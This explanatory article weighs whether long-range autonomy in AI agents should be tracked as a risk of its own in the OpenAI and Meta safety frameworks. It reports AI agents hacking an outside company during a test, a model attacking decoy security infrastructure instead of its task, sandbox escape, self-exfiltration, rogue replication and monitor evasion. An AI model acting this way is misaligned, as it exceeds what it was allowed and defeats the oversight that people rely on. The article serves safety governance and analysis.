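# Long-range autonomy in AI agents: should it be tracked as a risk of its own?

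## Background: tracked risks and the meaning of long-range autonomy

Long-range autonomy is the ability of an AI model to carry out a long sequence of actions towards a goal without a human directing it. The companies that build the most capable models publish lists of dangerous capabilities, test new models for them, and commit to safeguards for any model that has them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put autonomy on its list in December 2023. In April 2025 it moved most of that category to a list of subjects for further research. The dispute is over whether long-range autonomy is a danger worth tracking in itself, or only where it leads to some particular harm, such as a cyberattack.

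### Agents, safety frameworks and two sources of harm

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and runs it in a loop. The model issues an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model issues the next action. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing test opens the relevant files, edits a function, runs the test, reads the error message, edits again, and stops when the test passes. The programmer who made the request may be away the whole time. The loop itself doesn't limit how long the agent works or what kind of task it does.

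A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the core of such a policy is that the company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause if those mitigations aren't in place. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they differ in approach but share commitments on when to test, on drawing out a model's full ability during tests, and on internal and external oversight. An advantage of setting thresholds early is that the company makes its commitments before it has a finished product waiting to ship.

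Harm from a model can come from misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with a model's help, as when a professional hacker uses one to attack hundreds of companies at once. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developer or user did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI later built a test based on that case to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task.

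The defences differ too. Against malicious users, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, lists refusals that are hard to circumvent, monitoring of how people use the model, and limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. These do less when the threat comes from the model itself. For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five claims that could support a release. The first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and OpenAI names evaluations of long-range autonomy as the way to support this claim. The other four are that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems supervise what it does, and that the system around it gives it no means of doing damage.

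### The life of a tracked category

A tracked category is a capability area that OpenAI tests at every covered release and for which it sets thresholds and requires safeguards. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Covered releases include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents it uses only inside the company if they substantially advance what models can do. Cybersecurity is the useful category to follow because a model called Astra went through every stage of it in 2026.

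Work on a category starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how a model's capability contributes. In cybersecurity the worry is that attacks need scarce skill, and that a model which automates them would multiply their number and upset the present balance between attackers and defenders. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves each threat model. The harm at the end of it has to be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. (The risk has to pass further tests before OpenAI tracks it, one of them being that someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm.)

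That is a deliberately high bar, and many bad outcomes fall below it. OpenAI uses a much lower one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. That document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

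OpenAI then sets thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes this as the difference between amplifying existing pathways and introducing new ones. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical either by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

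OpenAI runs automated tests before every covered release. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI also conducts slower "deep dives" involving expert attackers, outside assessors and laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data had revealed the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser, it also built a chain of exploits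 that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file.

The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a finding based on all the evidence, including the test scores. The finding may come in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

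When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. A second document, the Safeguards Report, maps each way the harm could occur to a safeguard and to evidence that the safeguard works. For Astra, OpenAI covered both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and set up monitors for the model's reasoning and actions. It also trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests that use tricks to extract forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

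Version 2 of the framework has a placeholder rule for Critical capability, under which OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still only promised the update. That post also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. At the end of September, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework to codify the company's new training practices was still in preparation. As far as its public documents show, OpenAI settled the safeguards for its first Critical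 model in the weeks before launch. Tracking the risk led OpenAI to test the model and slow its development, but did not determine in advance which safeguards Critical capability requires.

The last step is the decision to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a rollout starting with a limited set of organisations, then extending to paying ChatGPT customers and developers in the days after, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier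 AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public.

A research category goes through very little of this process. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for the category, working on ways to measure it, and publishing summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and may recommend changes. Research categories have no thresholds, so a high score in one doesn't by itself hold up a release.

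### How autonomy came onto the list and left it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "Model autonomy". OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. It would let people run misuse at scale that adapts to changing conditions and evades attempts to shut it down. It was also a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of the company's servers (self-exfiltration), improve itself, or acquire resources. OpenAI called its initial list the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe that it could reasonably envision. A capability can serve as a tripwire if it is a step towards harm, even if it isn't harmful itself, and autonomy is a step towards several kinds of harm.

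The category had four levels:

- Low: the model can take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to.
- Medium: the model can reliably chain together varied actions and acquire resources, for instance by starting up a rented cloud server or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr. Alternatively, it can finish well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained codebase.
- High: the model can do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example is a code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code.
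- Critical: the model can survive and replicate "in the wild", at a profit and with minimal instruction; or it can copy itself out past the security then in force; or it can conduct AI research fully autonomously.

Under these levels, OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or below after mitigation, and could develop further only models that scored High or below. It therefore could not have released a model that scored High on autonomy, and would have had to stop developing one that scored Critical.

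The levels that triggered restrictions were narrower than the category's name suggests, though. High covered only machine-learning research. An agent that could run a business or a long fraud unaided, but was bad at training models, would not have reached it. Medium came closest to covering long-range action in general, but OpenAI could still release a Medium model. (OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in version 2, saying they had played no operational part.) Broad autonomy returned only at Critical, through replication and escape. OpenAI reasoned that people would find such a model very hard to control, and that it could probably make "unified, goal-directed plans across a variety of domains". The beta framework therefore tracked autonomy mainly through two things that autonomy makes possible, AI research and escape.

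In Version 2, OpenAI divided Model autonomy into three categories. It continued to track AI self-improvement, and made long-range autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" research categories. Nuclear and radiological capabilities also became a research category, and persuasion was removed from the framework. OpenAI kept tracking self-improvement because a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct risk that is plausible, new and potentially irreversible, and because it requires different tests from the other two. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for the other two were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories get, but that both categories justified more research and "could qualify in the future".

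This claim is about what was known in April 2025. OpenAI did not call autonomy harmless, and elsewhere in the same document it wrote that increasingly agentic systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

### Taking the 2025 definition apart

In version 2, long-range autonomy is a model's ability to execute, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a "High" threat model, including successful social engineering where the plan requires it.

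The definition of long-range autonomy covers only a model's ability to carry out such a sequence, not its inclination to start one. The narrower wording looks intentional, since two of the other research categories, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards, cover "ability and propensity".

OpenAI requires the sequence to be "long-horizon" but does not specify a number of steps, hours or dollars. Researchers often measure agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, but OpenAI sets no minimum length here. A two-hour break-in and a six-month campaign would both seem to qualify if they did the required damage.

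"Without being directed by a human" can mean two things. On a strict reading, it covers only a model that starts on its own initiative, and long-range autonomy would be about misalignment alone. On a loose reading, it also covers an agent that is given a goal but not the steps, as when a criminal names a bank as the target and leaves the rest to the agent. OpenAI pairs long-range autonomy with safeguards against misalignment, which favours the strict reading. But the Critical threshold for cybersecurity allows a human to supply the goal, and OpenAI paraphrases it as hacking "without a person guiding each step". The loose reading is probably more natural for a test of ability, since evaluators have to give the model some task.

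Social engineering means tricking people into handing over access or information, for example by posing as the IT department. In 2023 OpenAI tested for it under persuasion. The framework no longer includes persuasion, but social engineering still appears here as one of the tools an autonomous attacker may need. This makes the definition more demanding, because an agent that can defeat software but cannot trick people may not qualify.

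The remaining clause, "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", matters most for whether autonomy belongs on the list. The High level exists only within the tracked categories, so the definition relies on a harm from one of them and names none specific to long-range autonomy. OpenAI's example, a cyberattack, comes from cybersecurity.

Of the risk categories from which long-range autonomy could borrow a High threshold, only cybersecurity has one that includes something a model could do from start to finish by itself. The High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives a novice, so it involves a human by definition. For self-improvement, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and humans are again in charge. At High, long-range autonomy therefore more or less means the ability to conduct a serious cyberattack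 alone.

If an agent must be able to cause a High-level harm before it counts as autonomous, then nearly every model that counts will already have reached High in the category that covers that harm. Under this definition, evaluators can learn that a dangerous model is able to cause the harm alone, but they will rarely identify a dangerous model that the other categories missed, which is what OpenAI wanted from its tripwires in 2023.

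There is a fair case for defining it this way. An agent that can work for a week without hurting anyone is a good product, and a framework for preventing mass death shouldn't treat it as a hazard. OpenAI also still considers autonomy within the other categories. All three Critical thresholds include some form of it: completing the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention, finding and exploiting zero-days without human intervention, and fully automating AI research. So when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it was partly judging Astra's autonomy in one domain.

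But the definition fits poorly with the reason OpenAI gave for the demotion. According to OpenAI, a capability becomes a research category if it needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or if it causes no direct risk itself but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. OpenAI cited the first ground for long-range autonomy, saying that the threat models were immature, whereas its definition matches the second. More research can improve the threat models, but it can't give long-range autonomy a harm of its own while the definition places the harm elsewhere. To track long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have to rewrite the definition or accept a tracked category that exists to protect the others.

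The listed response also fits the second ground. A High or Critical finding in any tracked category triggers OpenAI's requirement for a report on safeguards against misalignment. One entry in the cybersecurity row also mentions long-range autonomy, and an argument over how to read it began in 2026. Beyond the required report, OpenAI wrote only that it would make decisions about safeguards "as this category matures".

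Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with long-range autonomy, and two of them were part of the same category until 2025.

| Concept | What it covers | Where the harm comes from | Status in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out, undirected, a long sequence of actions that suffices for a High threat model | Another category, such as cybersecurity | Research category |
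| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources, committing crimes | Its own: crimes that together amount to severe harm | Research category |
| AI self-improvement | Speeding up AI research, including work on the system itself | Its own: progress too fast for people to oversee | Tracked category |
| Propensity | How often a model does something that it is able to do | None alone; it bears on whether an ability leads to harm | Not a category; part of the definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards |

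For replication, OpenAI requires that the model cause the severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", whereas for long-range autonomy the harm must come through those capabilities. OpenAI also specifies that replication counts whether someone instructs the model or it acts on its own initiative. The potential response it lists is to convert replication into a tracked category, a step it does not list for long-range autonomy. In practice, an agent that could keep itself running for months while people tried to switch it off would need a great deal of long-range autonomy in the everyday sense, so a test of one ability will often provide evidence about the other.

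A model can reach the lower level of self-improvement without long-range autonomy, since it could speed up researchers' work just by answering their questions quickly and well. At the Critical level, self-improvement and long-range autonomy converge. One of OpenAI's two indicators for that level is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the other is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

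Propensity differs in kind from the other three, and OpenAI has published two results that show how far it can diverge from ability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoys in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. OpenAI was testing its own models in a simulated environment, and Astra may behave differently in other settings. Still, the definition of long-range autonomy provides only for evaluating ability, and that evaluation alone would have ranked Astra as the more dangerous model and missed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on the decoys.

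## The requirement of a concrete pathway to harm

The 2025 demotion follows from the view that a developer's safety framework should track a risk only when someone can describe how it leads to a specific severe harm. The ability to work unsupervised for a week doesn't meet that condition by itself, because it doesn't specify who would be harmed or how, whereas the ability to shut down hospital networks comes much closer to meeting it.

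### OpenAI's five criteria and their origin

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI turned this view into five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as a relevant risk only if it meets all of them:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm in the capability area, and frontier AI is what makes the pathway possible.
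2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model within the capability area ends in harm that meets OpenAI's high bar for severity.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using the tools and resources of, say, 2021. Scale, cost and the type of attacker all count, so an old crime can be new if AI lets a much less skilled person commit it.
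5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or they have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

OpenAI has promised to update the framework and may drop these criteria when it does. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the update as a rewrite.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published that February, had set four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept much of the wording, credited Meta in a footnote, and added measurability. Meta had required something similar under plausibility, where it had to define at least one threat scenario that it could simulate. Because OpenAI made measurability a separate condition, a danger can be well understood and still stay off the list if there is no good test for it.

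OpenAI also changed the baseline for "net new". Meta compared each outcome with what people could do using existing tools and resources. Read literally, that baseline rises as AI spreads, so a danger could stop counting as net new because AI had already made it common. OpenAI avoided this by suggesting a 2021 baseline and excluding frontier AI from it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the 2025 document, also excludes general-purpose AI from its baseline.

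Meta's "outcomes-led" method starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, maps the causal pathways that could produce them, and writes threat scenarios for parts of those pathways. Meta then works out what a model would have to be able to do in each scenario. Its 2025 list of outcomes included widespread economic damage from long-running fraud. In the matching scenario, a model automates a whole scam such as "pig butchering", in which the fraudster wins a victim's trust over time before taking the money. The model has to groom victims, coordinate across platforms and move the funds, at a much lower cost than the same service on the black market. Meta concludes that this requires, among other abilities, long-term planning and execution over many steps, using the web and other tools. This is long-range autonomy under another name, but Meta treated it as one of the abilities needed for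 fraud and gave it no threshold of its own.

Meta first tests for these enabling capabilities. If the model is too weak in them, training continues; otherwise, Meta tests whether it could carry the scenario through. The highest threshold in 2025 applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta would pause development of such a model and look for any remaining barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would write a new scenario for that barrier and reassess the model. Otherwise, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate mitigations.

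Meta's approach depends on bottlenecks. Each scenario covers a part of the pathway that Meta considers essential, so Meta infers that a model that can't get past that part can't bring about the outcome. This inference fails if the model can reach the outcome another way, and people who want autonomy tracked as its own risk worry about routes that Meta hasn't mapped.

### The case for requiring a pathway

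*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as identifying specific abilities "relevant to a threat scenario". In biology, such a scenario gives evaluators a list of steps to test. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It tests whether a model gives useful information across these stages, such as help with troubleshooting laboratory work, and whether it can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online. A high score then means that the model can help with a step that used to stop people. Evaluators have no such list for autonomy in general. They can measure how long an agent works before it fails, but they can't say whether an agent becomes dangerous at four hours or at four weeks.

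A threshold can be set without a pathway, though. The Frontier Model Forum also describes compute thresholds, which use the amount of processing power used in training as an advance proxy for what a model can do. OpenAI relies on legal compute thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework, and Meta treats any model trained with at least 10^26 operations as frontier AI. These thresholds determine which models are examined more closely. They don't indicate what could go wrong or what to do about it, so the argument from measurement is a stronger reason to require a pathway for thresholds that trigger safeguards than for thresholds that trigger tests.

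The better argument is probably that a safeguard needs a target. OpenAI's Safeguards Report has to match each route to harm with a safeguard. If the danger is a novice asking for help with a pathogen, the model can refuse, a monitor can catch the request, and OpenAI can restrict access. But it's unclear what to block if the danger is only that the model can work for a long time. A developer could cap the length of a session, but that would severely hamper legitimate work, and a determined user could continue in a new session.

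The argument for requiring a concrete pathway to harm applies better to refusals than to containment. The safeguards in OpenAI's November 2026 account of its practices include sandboxes during research and close monitoring of models used inside the company. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whether the agent tries to steal money or delete a database. OpenAI can therefore protect itself against an agent without predicting the particular harm, although it still has to decide which agents require these safeguards.

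Companies also have limited attention and money. Meta argued in 2025 that starting from outcomes let it concentrate on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons instead of spreading its efforts over theoretical risks that its technology might never present. It also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone", since that could hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic danger. Safeguards take compute as well, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that uses that much extra compute on every agent, whatever the agent can do, has less left to safeguard the models that can build weapons.

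A vague category also makes it easy to misclassify models. If the threshold for autonomy were the ability to finish a day's work without help, good coding and bookkeeping agents would cross it, and the developer would have to apply the strictest safeguards to its ordinary products or find reasons to ignore its own rule. If the threshold were complete independence from people in every domain, some models might become dangerous long before any model crossed it. A concrete pathway to harm gives the developer a reason to set the threshold at a particular level.

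These are good reasons, but the risks already on the lists don't fully meet the standard they set. In 2025, Meta admitted that evaluation science could not definitively measure how much a model helps an attacker, and left the judgement to its experts and senior managers. OpenAI also relies on what it calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If expert judgement is enough for biological risks, a lack of exact measurements is not by itself a reason to leave autonomy off the lists.

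### Long-range autonomy against the five criteria

OpenAI hasn't said which of the five criteria long-range autonomy fails. Its own descriptions of the capability, set beside those of two capabilities that it does track, go most of the way to an answer:

| Criterion | Long-range autonomy | Biological capability | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Only through another category, such as a cyberattack | Yes: the model helps a novice create a known biological threat | Yes, though the pathway ends with people losing oversight, not with a named harm |
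| Measurable | In part: general tests don't track harm closely, and tests that do belong to another category | Yes: tests cover five stages of creating a threat | In part: OpenAI can compare the pace of research with 2024 |
| Severe | Only if the borrowed harm is severe | Yes: terror attacks at High, possibly millions of deaths at Critical | Probably: OpenAI expects severe consequences but calls them hard to predict |
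| Net new | Yes: in 2021, software could not run such a campaign undirected | Yes, where the model adds enough to the tools of 2021 | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on the borrowed harm | Yes: society has few safeguards against a new agent of the worst class | Potentially irremediable, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI's first criterion, plausibility, requires the harm to lie "in the capability area". It's easy to describe a pathway in which an undirected agent does great damage by searching a payment network for weak points, breaking in, hiding, and disrupting transactions for days. But this harm lies in cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracks, so listing it again under autonomy would count the same danger twice. The same problem arises with severity, which also requires a threat model within the capability area.

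Long-range autonomy is hard to measure as a separate risk. Two agents may be equally good at long tasks and differ completely in their ability to hack, so a general test of long tasks doesn't closely track an agent's potential for cyberattacks. A test in which the agent has to plan and carry out an attack alone would track it closely, but that is a cybersecurity test. A general test would become informative if research showed that performance on long, harmless tasks predicts performance on harmful ones across several domains.

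Novelty is the easiest criterion for autonomy to meet. People could already mount serious cyberattacks in 2021, but they needed skilled staff throughout. An agent that replaces those staff changes who can attack, how much an attack costs, and how many attacks can run at once.

A long sequence of actions can meet the fifth criterion, even though people have time to notice and intervene, because the criterion applies to the outcome and not to the preparation. An agent could prepare for six months and do all of its damage in an hour. However, Meta says that harms which unfold gradually may not satisfy its criteria. It describes one case in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI, people lose the skills to check them, and intervention gradually becomes infeasible when the systems malfunction. This pathway depends on autonomy itself and doesn't involve a cyberattack. Meta lists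 it as an emerging risk that needs more research. Whether it could still qualify as irremediable depends on how hard it would be for people to take back control.

Autonomy therefore fails on plausibility and severity because of OpenAI's definition, and only its failure on measurability is due to the state of research. None of these failures is evidence that the risk is small.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear and radiological capabilities supports this reading. OpenAI moved them to the research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it didn't suggest that a nuclear attack would be mild. A capability's place on the list can reflect what a company can investigate as much as how bad the outcome would be.

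Self-improvement doesn't fit a strict pathway requirement well, because OpenAI tracks it without describing the whole pathway to harm. According to OpenAI, the danger is that AI research speeds up until the company's oversight practices can no longer identify and mitigate new risks, including risks to human control of the system. OpenAI doesn't say what happens after that, and calls the consequences "hard-to-predict". At the High level, the only safeguard it lists specifically for self-improvement is tighter security.

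OpenAI can defend treating self-improvement differently from long-range autonomy. Self-improvement has its own evaluations and a reasonably clear indicator in the pace of model development, and it could affect every other risk at once. But OpenAI describes the combination of long-range autonomy and cyber capability in nearly the same terms. A model that got past sandboxes and monitors could compromise the company's ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". If a pathway to lost oversight is enough for one capability, OpenAI needs some other reason to exclude the second. The best available reason is that long-range autonomy leads to lost oversight only when combined with hacking skill, whereas faster AI research can outpace oversight without it.

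### Replication as a pathway of autonomy's own

Replication, in which an AI system spreads outside anyone's control, is the hardest case for the claim that autonomy has no harm of its own. In 2024, METR worked on a threat model of this kind called "rogue replication". OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation includes the steps to harm, from survival and copying to crimes that together cause severe harm. Meta describes the start of the same chain. A model exploits a security flaw to get its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, then gathers computing power or money to help with whatever it is trying to do.

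This is a causal pathway, and evaluators can test parts of it separately. They can check whether an agent can rent a server under a false identity, install a copy of a model on it, earn enough to pay the bill, and move when the host closes the account. Computer worms copied themselves long before 2021, but they couldn't run a business or devise a new fraud when the old one stopped working. Replication therefore does well on plausibility and novelty, and passably on measurement.

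Severity is harder to establish, because a population of agents can pay its own server bills without doing much harm. Causing $200 billion in damage would take 200,000 copies, each successful enough at crime to cause $1 million of it. The number would be lower if some copies did far more damage than others, and higher if copies competed for the same victims or if banks and police adapted. A threat model for replication has to explain how a few surviving copies become a population of that size, and why people wouldn't notice as it grew.

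Whether the harm is irremediable depends on much the same question. Replication is an expensive nuisance if cloud companies can identify the copies and switch them off, but there may be no feasible remedy if the copies can hide among ordinary customers and replace losses faster than people find them. A test of whether one agent can copy itself once doesn't settle this, because the answer depends mainly on whether growth outpaces detection.

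OpenAI narrowed the category further by excluding harm that uses capabilities covered by its tracked categories. In Meta's example of a containment failure, the agent hacks its way out of the company, so its first step uses a cyber capability. Replication fits OpenAI's definition most clearly when someone has already leaked or published the weights, so that the agent doesn't need to hack its way out, and the agent then supports itself through fraud or other crimes that require little hacking skill. That scenario is coherent, but the definition excludes some of the most obvious ones.

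Later work hasn't made replication a full category. Meta still lists it among emerging outcomes, for which it considers existing evaluations too immature. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR has also studied the related risk that AI systems could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies.

Autonomy therefore has a candidate pathway to harm of its own, through replication, although the later steps have gaps. OpenAI can say that long-range autonomy has no such pathway partly because it put replication in a different category when it split Model autonomy in 2025. Researchers could fill the gaps by studying how cloud companies detect abuse or how much criminal markets can absorb.

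Meta's treatment of physical autonomy shows what that research might look like. Its sample outcome is mass death, injury or destruction from an AI system running physical machinery, such as a swarm of commercial drones, without meaningful supervision. To rule the danger out, Meta suggests starting with a simple test of whether the model can, in a simulation, fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a house. If it can't, Meta may conclude that it couldn't do so in the real world either. If it can handle moderately complex goals of this kind, Meta could move to a controlled physical test. Meta doesn't yet treat physical autonomy as a full risk domain, but it has turned a broad worry about autonomous machines into a task that a model passes or fails.

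### Capabilities that weaken safeguards

Long-range autonomy also fits OpenAI's second reason for putting a capability on the research list, which is that the capability could weaken safeguards without directly causing harm. An agent that can work on a problem for days has more chances to find a hole in its sandbox than one that stops after ten minutes.

One can take this as a reason to track autonomy less. An agent that evades its monitor but can't hack, build a weapon or speed up AI research is little closer to causing mass harm. The danger arises only when autonomy is combined with such an ability, so it makes sense to wait until one appears. OpenAI follows this logic for several research categories, and two of its rules require no separate threshold. If a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, its safeguards must withstand any ability or inclination to undermine them that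 OpenAI has found in the model. For sandbagging, OpenAI either finds a way to draw out the model's full ability or assumes a cautious upper estimate of it.

A capability that weakens safeguards can increase several risks at once. If a model becomes much better at evading monitors, every safety argument that relies on monitoring becomes weaker, in biology as well as in cybersecurity. A dead smoke alarm battery doesn't cause fires, but people check the battery on a schedule rather than waiting for smoke. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should want to know how autonomous a model is before another evaluation shows that it is dangerous.

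OpenAI's own safety arguments also give a reason to track long-range autonomy. To argue that a misaligned model is safe because it lacks autonomy, OpenAI has to test for autonomy. That argument is getting weaker as agents improve, and OpenAI's Critical finding already rules it out for Astra. The other defences include supervision and limits on what the model can access. How long the model can pursue a plan matters for both, since a monitor that catches a single forbidden command may miss a plan made up of fifty individually harmless ones.

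The second ground, that long-range autonomy causes no direct harm, is therefore a good reason not to give it a harm threshold like the one for biological weapons, but it doesn't justify leaving it out of routine testing. Version 2 ties these two decisions together by guaranteeing thresholds and routine tests only to tracked categories.

Meta has since shown that a developer can keep the criteria and relax the requirement for a specific harm. It added loss of control to its main list and defined two outcomes in which people lose a means of controlling AI. In one, the company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and in the other, it can no longer monitor the model in operation. Meta did not list the catastrophes that might follow, because many of them may not be foreseeable. It assumes that a system that no longer performs as intended and that nobody can correct would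 eventually cause catastrophic harm.

Much depends on that assumption. A model could escape monitoring and then do nothing very harmful, and Meta gives no estimate of how often catastrophe would follow. But the assumption lets Meta test for something specific, which is whether a model can consistently finish software tasks that take a skilled person two hours or more. A model that can do so goes on to harder and more realistic evaluations, but passing the two-hour mark doesn't by itself make it high-risk. This measure of autonomy would be far too crude as a limit on release, but it is good enough to decide which models need a closer look.

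OpenAI has also moved towards limits that don't begin with a particular harm, such as an attack or an epidemic. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control over the future. The post proposes shared standards and doesn't change the admission criteria in the Preparedness Framework. But if a company can justify general limits on capability this way, it can't easily dismiss long-range autonomy just because the threat model for it is unfinished.

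## The argument for tracking autonomy in its own right

People who want autonomy tracked as a risk again have four main arguments. Two would justify a separate category if they are sound: nobody can list every danger in advance, and safety tests may stop working on very capable agents. The other two are that autonomy makes many kinds of harm more likely at once, and that safeguards against malicious users don't stop a model that acts alone. The last two are good reasons for developers to include autonomy in their existing threat models, but they don't require a separate category.

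### Dangers that nobody has listed

Fortune (2025) reported that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework split AI safety and security experts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), a review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that long-range autonomy and replication are distinct threats, but wanted the company to track both. He rejected the claim that the threat models for them were immature, because autonomy was emerging rapidly and a report on RepliBench, a new replication benchmark, had just suggested that models were close to being able to replicate.

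His larger complaint was about the requirement of a pathway. He called the general approach of defending only against moves one can lay out in detail "doomed", especially for autonomy and replication. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer that tracks only dangers with an identified pathway prepares only for the dangers it has thought of.
2. An agent more capable than the people at that company, acting in an open-ended world, can find routes to harm that they haven't thought of.
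3. The longer an agent can act without direction, the more of these routes it can follow to the end.
4. So the developer should track autonomy itself, without waiting for a pathway.

Mowshowitz defends the first two premises. He doesn't spell out the third, but without it the argument would support tracking intelligence in general just as well as tracking autonomy.

An example from chess makes the second premise easier to accept. A casual player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will decide the game. But the premise applies only to agents that outclass the people preparing for them, and Mowshowitz grants that a list can work when people can clearly anticipate everything a model does. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle whether models have passed that point. In version 2, OpenAI had already described models getting past sandboxes, so its list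 included the general route, but that did not prevent the attack.

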